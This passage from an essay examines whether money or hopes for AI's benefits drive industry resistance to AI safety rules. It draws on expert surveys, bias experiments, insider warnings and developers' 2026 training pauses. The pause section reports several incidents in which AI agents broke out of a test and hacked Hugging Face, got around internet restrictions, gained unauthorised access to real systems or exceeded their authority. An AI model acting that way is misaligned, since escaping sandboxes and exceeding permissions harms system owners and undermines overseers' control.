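
Political money is only one way to influence officials. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how the industry might achieve regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management, which is possible because developers decide what outsiders learn about their models. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

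Agenda-setting could explain much that lobbying reports can't. If officials spend a year discussing whether states or Congress should regulate AI, they may spend much less time on what the rules should require. But the study describes how experts think influence works and doesn't measure how much of it there is. The seventeen experts may also be inclined to think the problem serious because they study it for a living, and they were interviewed before the biggest election spending and the preemption vote.

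The information part of the theory is easier to test. In information capture, companies gain control by supplying so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. Federal agencies that are considering a rule or gathering views usually invite written comments, which anyone can submit and most agencies must publish. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in comments on 40 federal requests related to AI.

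The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and it did fairly well when tested against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research, legal material, government documents and websites, and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

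Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than almost everyone else. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

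Tran and colleagues find little sign of information capture through public comments alone. They also suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way to delay regulation, since the companies supply so little evidence themselves. This is plausible, but the data can't show why a company cited little evidence. A developer may be describing its own systems, on which nobody else has published anything, or it may be saving its best material for a private meeting.

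Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did. The researchers suggest a possible division of labour, in which companies make general statements and their associations supply the legal arguments. Something similar seems to have happened with SB 53, when Google and Meta said little and an association they both belong to asked for amendments.

The study measures what officials received but not what they did with it, and the earlier research it reviews is mixed on that question. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses influence final rules more than others do. But Love found that, in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment they are rejecting to show courts that they considered it,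 so a company can appear throughout a rule's record without having changed the rule.

### Lobbying as information, and money on both sides

Lobbyists reply that much of their work is explaining things. Officials have to make decisions about a technology they can't easily inspect, and developers know the most about it. Anthropic stood to lose a great deal of money in the dispute over Fable 5, but officials would have known less about the flaw if they had refused to hear the company's account.

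Companies also learn things through lobbying. "A lot of it is companies trying to understand what's coming", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in an article that Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm, republished. Some lobbying aims to obtain things from government rather than avoid rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI raised subjects including copyright and protection from antitrust law when it shares information with rivals, which could be useful for safety.

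All this is a good reason not to treat every dollar in the filings as resistance to regulation, but the information companies give officials still isn't neutral. A company can tell officials only the truth and still leave out its worst test results, and an official who hears from seven of its lobbyists and no independent expert will get a one-sided picture. Officials could reduce the problem by paying for their own experts or by requiring developers to publish test results. Companies that see lobbying mainly as a way to inform the government should not object to either.

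The other objection to the idea that industry money decides policy is that both sides now spend large sums. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was wrong by October 2026. Public First says that it spent more than Leading the Future, and Anthropic, which backs stricter rules than its rivals do, declared more federal lobbying than OpenAI. Anthropic's lobbyists also work on issues other than safety, but AI companies no longer all make the same demand.

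Opposing sums can cancel each other out, as they may have done in Manhattan. If so, each side's money might matter a great deal, and the result would change if one side stopped spending. Both networks therefore have a reason to keep spending even when neither gains anything. For the same reason, seeing no effect of money in a race doesn't prove that there was none.

The two rich networks also don't represent everybody. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and both get most of their money from the technology industry. They disagree about how strictly to regulate frontier developers and who should do it, but neither has spent its millions on candidates who want to stop the development of more powerful AI. If Wei's experts are right about agenda-setting, the positions that neither network funds may matter more than the choice between the two networks' positions.

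## Whether people without a financial stake judge the risk differently

Money's effect on judgement should be easier to study than its effect on a politician's vote, because many people know AI well without having a financial stake in it. If perceived benefits drive the resistance to safety rules, people who expect great things from AI should resist the rules whether or not they would profit. If the profit motive drives it, two people with the same hopes for AI should disagree about a rule when only one of them would lose money by it.

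| | Has money at stake | Has no money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Expects great benefits | Both explanations predict resistance | Only the benefits explanation predicts resistance |
| Expects small benefits | Only the interest explanation predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

Andreessen expects great benefits from AI and has invested in it, so either could explain his opposition to regulation. We can learn more from academics who expect as much as he does but own no shares, and from employees of AI companies who expect little from the technology. There can't be many such employees, since few people spend their careers on something they think unimportant.

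### Hopeful experts who still want regulation

The best comparison comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. About two thirds worked at universities and a fifth at private companies. Only 12% of the expert sample completed the survey, so the expert results describe the respondents and not the whole field.

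Pew asked both groups whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or that it would not go far enough. The full results, published by Pew Research Center (2025), allow a comparison of hopes, fears and views on regulation:

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| AI's impact on medical care will be positive | 44% | 84% |
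| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| More concerned that regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |
| More concerned that regulation will go too far | 21% | 28% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive impact, but about equally likely to want more regulation. The two groups differed by 39 points on expecting a positive impact and by 7 points on fearing overregulation. If high expectations alone turned people against rules, the gap on overregulation should have been larger.

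The published tables don't show how individual experts combined their answers, but the totals set some limits. Only 28% of experts feared too much regulation, while 56% expected a positive impact, so at most half of the optimists feared too much regulation. 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them, and 56% worried that regulation would fall short, so at least 32% of all the experts must have held both views.

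In the question, "regulating its use" could mean privacy law or rules on hiring software, and an expert who wants those may still think audits of frontier models are a waste of time.

Pew also split some answers by employer:

| | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned | 45% | 54% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 75% | 80% |
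| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |

With roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, chance alone could produce gaps of seven or eight points, so the gaps in hope are small or doubtful. The gap in trust is 21 points, which chance can't explain. Company experts seem to differ from university experts more in how far they trust companies with AI than in what they expect of it. That is roughly what the interest explanation predicts, though company experts might also trust companies because they see careful work that outsiders don't. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

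Pew did not break down by employer the answers to its question about too much or too little regulation, which would have been the most direct test. Its company experts also weren't mainly frontier developers, because the list of conferences included events on AI in finance and health care. Some academics have financial interests too, because they consult for companies, and 40% of the experts were students, some of whom presumably hoped for jobs in the industry.

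The experts' hopes differed much more by gender than by employer. Among men, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of women. Whatever explains this 27-point gap, a company salary can't be the main reason experts are hopeful.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked AI practitioners and the public similar questions more recently and found both groups less optimistic, with 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public favourable about AI's long-term impact. The samples differ from Pew's, so this doesn't prove that either group became less hopeful. Practitioners were again more optimistic than the public on nearly everything.

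### How much danger researchers see

The comparison has to cover judgments of risk as well as hope, because the benefits explanation concerns people who accept that the risk is real. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, announcing the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to almost 20,000 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and about 10% replied.

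In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. The exact wording seems to matter little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, with medians of 5% or 10%. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to reply.

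Portfolio also notes that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues. Limited evidence suggests that these missing researchers would see more danger than the ones who answered, the opposite of what we would expect if a stake in AI made people play down the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, in interviews, academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier companies that AI could take over AI research and then improve itself very rapidly. One participant said that his company's leaders raised the worry themselves and encouraged staff to think about it. Another said that academics who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

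Academics who own no shares can therefore still have a stake in their reputation among colleagues who reward doubt, which makes them a less neutral comparison than they first appear. The interviews also suggest that if money affects people at frontier companies, it doesn't do so by making them think AI is harmless. It could still affect how much weight they give to the danger, or whether they think their own company can manage it.

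Fewer surveys ask researchers how to respond to the danger. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on one in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### The public's answers

In an AP-NORC poll of American adults described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

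Support for a pause depends on how pollsters describe it. CNBC found in 2026 that 52% of voters favoured one until Congress acts. In September the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily halt advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

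In NBC's exit poll for the November election, two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about six in ten said the same, but only about a quarter called AI a crucial factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

One way to test the two explanations is to see whether people who expect more from AI also want fewer rules. The closest evidence is a CBS News exit poll, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), in which voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having a data centre in their community than voters who thought it would do more harm. Hardly any of these voters work for a frontier developer, so the result fits the benefits explanation. But a data centre is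 a large building that uses a lot of power, so openness to having one nearby is a poor measure of what someone thinks about testing models for bioweapons risks.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Most thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the country had to develop it faster than China. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it altogether, and more saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it. Many people evidently see no contradiction between hoping for new medicines and wanting limits on AI.

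People who wanted restrictions were especially likely to expect AI to take jobs, so the public has a financial stake too. A truck driver in Minnesota told the pollsters' reporter that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. His wages give him a reason to want AI slowed down, just as an executive's shares give the executive a reason to want it to go ahead. If we discount what the executive says about risk for that reason, we should discount the driver's view a little too.

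### When a useful thing feels safe

Someone with no money in AI may still underestimate its risk because they like the idea of it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling. The more beneficial something seems, the less risky people tend to think it is. In reality, risk and benefit often rise together, because society tolerates dangerous things such as surgery only when they are useful.

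Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of activities and technologies, and some had to answer quickly. Those students tended more strongly to rate beneficial things as safe and useless things as dangerous. With less time to consider risk and benefit separately, they presumably relied more on a general feeling.

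The other experiment is more relevant to AI. Students read a short text about a technology such as nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Some texts described its benefits as large or small, and others described its risks as high or low. The texts about benefits contained no information about risk, yet students who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risk. Those who read that the risk was low tended to raise their estimate of the benefits.

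By the same mechanism, someone who reads a long essay about AI curing cancer may come away thinking that AI is safer, although the essay gave them no reason to. Perceived benefits would then explain resistance to regulation even in people who aren't greedy. This explanation is less flattering than Bostrom's, because his heart patient knowingly accepts the danger, while people who follow their feelings never quite notice it and so don't weigh it against anything.

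These were students who spent a few minutes on technologies that most of them had no reason to study. AI researchers have had years to think, and their answers don't follow the pattern well. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The affect heuristic seems more likely to influence a minister or an investor who thinks about AI only briefly. Pew's figures are also consistent with the heuristic, since experts expected more benefit and less harm than the public did, but the experts also knew more about the subject, which could produce the same result.

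### When a role changes the reading of the evidence

Motivated reasoning is harder to demonstrate outside a laboratory, because people with different stakes usually differ in other ways too. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the stakes at random. They gave pairs of students the testimony from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. If they failed to agree, both paid costs and a judge's award determined the payment.

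Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what the judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. Although both sides had read the same pages, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than their opponents, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher. They probably believed their guesses, since nobody else would see them and a close guess earned a bonus.

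A later experiment tested when the bias arises by telling some students their role before they read the testimony and others only afterwards. The two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 when students knew their role first, compared with about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6%. Knowing their role mostly changed how students interpreted the evidence as they read it, and had less effect on evidence they had already read. Warning students about the bias had little effect, since they expected it to affect their opponent. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case helped a great deal.

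The researchers found something similar among professionals when they asked presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable with their own. The union presidents picked districts where teachers earned about $700 more on average than in those the board presidents picked. People arguing over AI often have to choose comparisons too. Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, chose tobacco as a precedent, and Amodei, a developer, chose nuclear power.

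Much of this applies to AI developers. They know their role before they read any safety result, the evidence is at least as ambiguous as in a court case, and they have millions of dollars at stake instead of a few. But both students in a pair saw the same testimony, whereas developers see a good deal that outsiders don't, so their disagreement with critics may come from what they know. The students also didn't ignore the evidence entirely. A bias of this size could sway someone who was nearly undecided about a bill, but it can't easily explain why estimates of the chance of extinction range from well below 1% to about 50%.

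The best-known evidence from a real industry concerns tobacco. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking damages health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it doesn't, compared with 10 of the other 75. An article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status made no significant difference once Barnes and Bero took the industry ties into account.

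Of the reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% found passive smoking harmless, compared with 13% of the rest, though all of them could read the same studies. These figures don't establish that the money changed their minds, because tobacco companies could look for scientists who already had doubts and then fund them, much as Baum expected AI companies to do with sceptics.

Some of the highest estimates of danger come from AI companies' own researchers, so it is hard to find evidence that funding affects whether people think AI could be catastrophic. If funding does affect judgement, it more likely affects whether people trust companies to handle the danger, which is where the company and university experts surveyed by Pew disagreed. Reviewers of passive smoking had death rates to study, but no such data exist for superintelligence. Without them, a financial stake can influence judgement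 more easily, and it is much harder to show afterwards who was biased.

### Doubters who would not profit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, are among the best-known sceptics without an obvious financial reason to resist regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools. This would give people time to notice problems and stay in control. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to learn from and no tested theory to use instead. By this standard, the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey measures researchers' feelings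 rather than the actual danger.

They also doubt some of the remedies. They argue that restricting who may build or publish powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly prepared if a dangerous model got out anyway. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks.

Neither perceived benefits nor the profit motive explains this sincere doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, so they aren't carried away by its benefits. They have a public reputation as sceptics and books to sell, but a safety law would threaten neither. Their arguments show that an informed person can oppose a licensing system without being paid to, but not whether a company that makes the same arguments believes them.

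Narayanan and Kapoor argue against licences but support measures that produce better evidence about AI, such as transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A lobbyist who uses their case against licences but also fights disclosure has accepted only the part of their position that suits the industry. SB 53 consists largely of the kinds of measure they support, so the industry groups that opposed it couldn't have got their position from Narayanan and Kapoor.

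### Insiders who speak against their interest

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take anyone's vested shares, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is very good evidence that he meant what he said.

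In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff criticise them openly and to set up anonymous ways of reporting dangers to boards, regulators and independent experts. They wrote that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, but accused companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Several signatories withheld their names, so they evidently expected to face consequences for speaking out.

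Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), responding to the suspicion some people have that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the technology is. He added that many executives and senior researchers use calmer words with the press than they do in private. Evan Hubinger, who still works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

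The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and too many of them come from safety teams.

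When asked why he stayed, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He may well be right about his work, but that belief also lets a person keep a well-paid job at a company he considers dangerous. He could be sincere and still biased, as Babcock's students were. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers they should be suspicious of her because a lab was paying her.

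Far more employees signed a later letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had over 1,100 signatories at its launch. Signing as one of 1,100 is much safer than signing as one of thirteen, and a joint slowdown wouldn't leave an employee's own company behind its rivals. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of personal sacrifice than Kokotajlo's refusal, but much better evidence that the worry is common.

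These people spoke out despite having a stake in AI, so a stake doesn't determine what someone believes. Financial interest may still influence what companies do. An employee who thinks the company is reckless may resign, leaving the decisions to someone else. Each such resignation makes the remaining staff, on average, slightly more comfortable with the company's course.

### Whether the belief or the job came first

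People who expect AI to cure diseases are more likely to work for or invest in AI companies than people who expect little from it. Financial stakes and belief in AI's benefits would therefore be correlated even if money never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers are hopeful about AI and 500 are not. If companies hire 40% of the hopeful ones and 10% of the others, they employ 200 hopeful researchers and 50 who are not. Of the 750 who work elsewhere, 300 are hopeful. In a poll, 80% of company staff would say they were hopeful, compared with 40% of the other researchers, even though nobody had changed their mind.

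Pew found a gap in hope of only eight points between company and university experts. Selection and motivated reasoning should both make company staff more hopeful, so neither can have had a very large effect on this question unless something else offset it. Some researchers take jobs at frontier developers because they think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer. Their presence may be what offsets these effects, and it would help explain the high estimates of risk at those companies.

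Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event at Harvard nearly the same question about extinction that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Before anyone spoke, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event about AI and extinction tend to be worried already.

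Following the same people over time would help separate the causes. Researchers could ask a group of academics about risk, benefits and particular bills every year, and compare those who moved to a frontier developer with those who stayed. If the movers were more hopeful before they moved, that would be selection. But suppose both groups began with an average risk estimate of 12%, and the movers' estimate fell to 9% while the stayers' rose to 14%. The move would then account for about five points. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, so some of them have probably answered more than once. If it could link their answers without revealing their identities, it might already have some of the data.

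Even a change of opinion after the move could come from what new employees learn about the models and the safety work that outsiders don't know. Employees who sell their shares but keep their jobs would provide a better test. They know as much as before and have less to lose from a strict law, so if their opinion of the law improves, information can't be the reason. The company would have to arrange the sale for everybody, since people who choose to sell may already have lost faith in the company.

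The cheapest way to test this would be to copy Babcock's design. An experimenter could give several hundred people the text of the Massachusetts proposal and the same evidence about AI risk, and randomly assign each person to advise either a developer or the state. Before advising, participants would privately estimate how much the reviews would reduce the risk and how long they would delay a release, with a bonus for coming close to a neutral panel's estimates. Any consistent difference between the two groups would come from the role alone.

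## What developers gave up when safety cost them money

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training runs or releases several times because of safety concerns, though no law required it. A delay can lose a company sales and let competitors get ahead, so these decisions are better evidence of motive than speeches or survey answers.

The two explanations imply different preferences about slowing down alone or with rivals. As in the earlier example of a two-month delay, a developer that stops alone risks losing its market, but its customers can buy from a rival. A company that dislikes delay because it harms the public should therefore find it easier to slow down alone, while one that dislikes losing revenue should much prefer that its rivals slow down too. A third motive, fear of catastrophe, can also make a developer want its rivals to slow down.

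| Main concern | Slowing down alone | Everyone slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits too large to delay | Tolerable, because customers have substitutes | Opposes |
| Revenue and market position | Avoids, unless the delay is cheap or pays for itself | Accepts, if it keeps its place |
| Fear of catastrophe | Accepts, unless careless rivals would gain too much | Wants |

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

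In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its stricter protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs", but it expected protections for later levels to be much harder. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

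Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the promise with two narrower commitments to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. If the leaders are close together and one of them lacks strong protections, the policy requires no delay.

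Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The two commitments follow from this safety argument. But the situations they cover are also those in which a delay would cost Anthropic the least money, so a company guided by revenue could have written the same policy.

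The timing fits the interest explanation a little better. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it required any sacrifice. On the other hand, the company could have kept the promise in name by defining the later levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said it had considered and rejected this, and it openly accepted the damage to its reputation. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

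Anthropic said little in the policy about the benefits the public would lose in a pause. It mostly blamed competition, slow governments and tests that couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous.

### Models held back from customers

Anthropic nevertheless gave up more after dropping the pledge than it had while the pledge was in force. It held back Mythos, then its most capable model, from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Gizmodo reported that in early April the company also began moving staff, including around 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, and put that work ahead of research where necessary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized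 actions* (2026) reported that product teams paused new features.

Most of this happened before Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale at the start of June, so it's hard to dismiss as a show for investors. The company had a selfish reason for caution, since a large cyberattack by criminals using Mythos would have damaged its business. But a company that cared only about this year's sales would probably have released the model sooner.

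A developer can keep using a model it doesn't release. In August Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2, but its staff were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that does this gives up sales but keeps much of the advantage in research. The public still bears the risk that the model escapes or is stolen but gets none of its direct benefits, so someone worried mainly about lost benefits should dislike this arrangement.

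### The pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI later explained that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout. On 3 September, six days after the restart, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

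If the pause delayed Astra by two weeks, OpenAI lost about 4% of a year's sales of the model, or less if customers bought its older models meanwhile. A second breach could have cost far more. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking that autumn, a 5% fall would be $70 billion. A $1 billion pause would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a fall by about 1.5 percentage points. Both costs are guesses, but they show that a purely commercial company could have made the same choice. Officials were also watching OpenAI. They had asked it to limit an earlier release in June, and it told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

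Anthropic paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer, after incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a British government test. OODA Loop reported that most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, though some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic did not disclose the pause until 31 August, so publicity is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

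OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

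Shelving Astra that close to release was a bigger sacrifice than delaying a training run by two weeks. But business customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its authority either, and might sue over any damage it caused. OpenAI also followed Astra with another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it still had something new to sell. It could have shelved Astra to protect its revenue or to protect the public.

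### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most expensive unilateral step may be Anthropic's latest, which was to delay pretraining its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, and will delay further if the improvements aren't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

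Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If all this growth came from better models, and a six-week delay pushed the whole curve back by six weeks, revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower than without the delay. At the July to September level, that is more than $2.5 billion a quarter. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic also grows by finding new customers for existing models.

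The delay does more harm to the developer's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

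Several things make the delay less impressive. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the reasons for missing it. A false statement in a share prospectus would carry legal risk, however. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. And the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

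METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The summer's pauses evidently hadn't stopped the acceleration. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is about 12% of one year.

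| Step in 2026 | Main thing given up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Early sales and part of its lead | The hold ended in June |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of riskier training | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI set a condition for resuming, not a date |
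| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release | GPT-6.1 Sol followed |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | The start is planned for January 2027 |

### What investors heard

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, in an $81 billion offering. It told investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. It also disclosed the pretraining delay and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the list still shows that Anthropic's management expected safety to cost money and told investors so before they bought shares.

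Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reports that the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic has promised investors the process that Amodei wants the law to slow down. These positions are compatible if the law applies to everyone, because Anthropic wouldn't then fall behind by obeying it.

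Anthropic is under more pressure from its computing bills than from shareholders' votes, since the founders keep control through a special class of share. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites $475 billion in commitments for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $5.5 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company is training a new model. During a delay, it can use the capacity to serve customers or do safety research. It had $131 billion on hand, so it can afford a six-week delay, though a year's pause would be much harder to afford.

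Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November, the day Amodei publicised the delay in an essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

### Offers to slow down together

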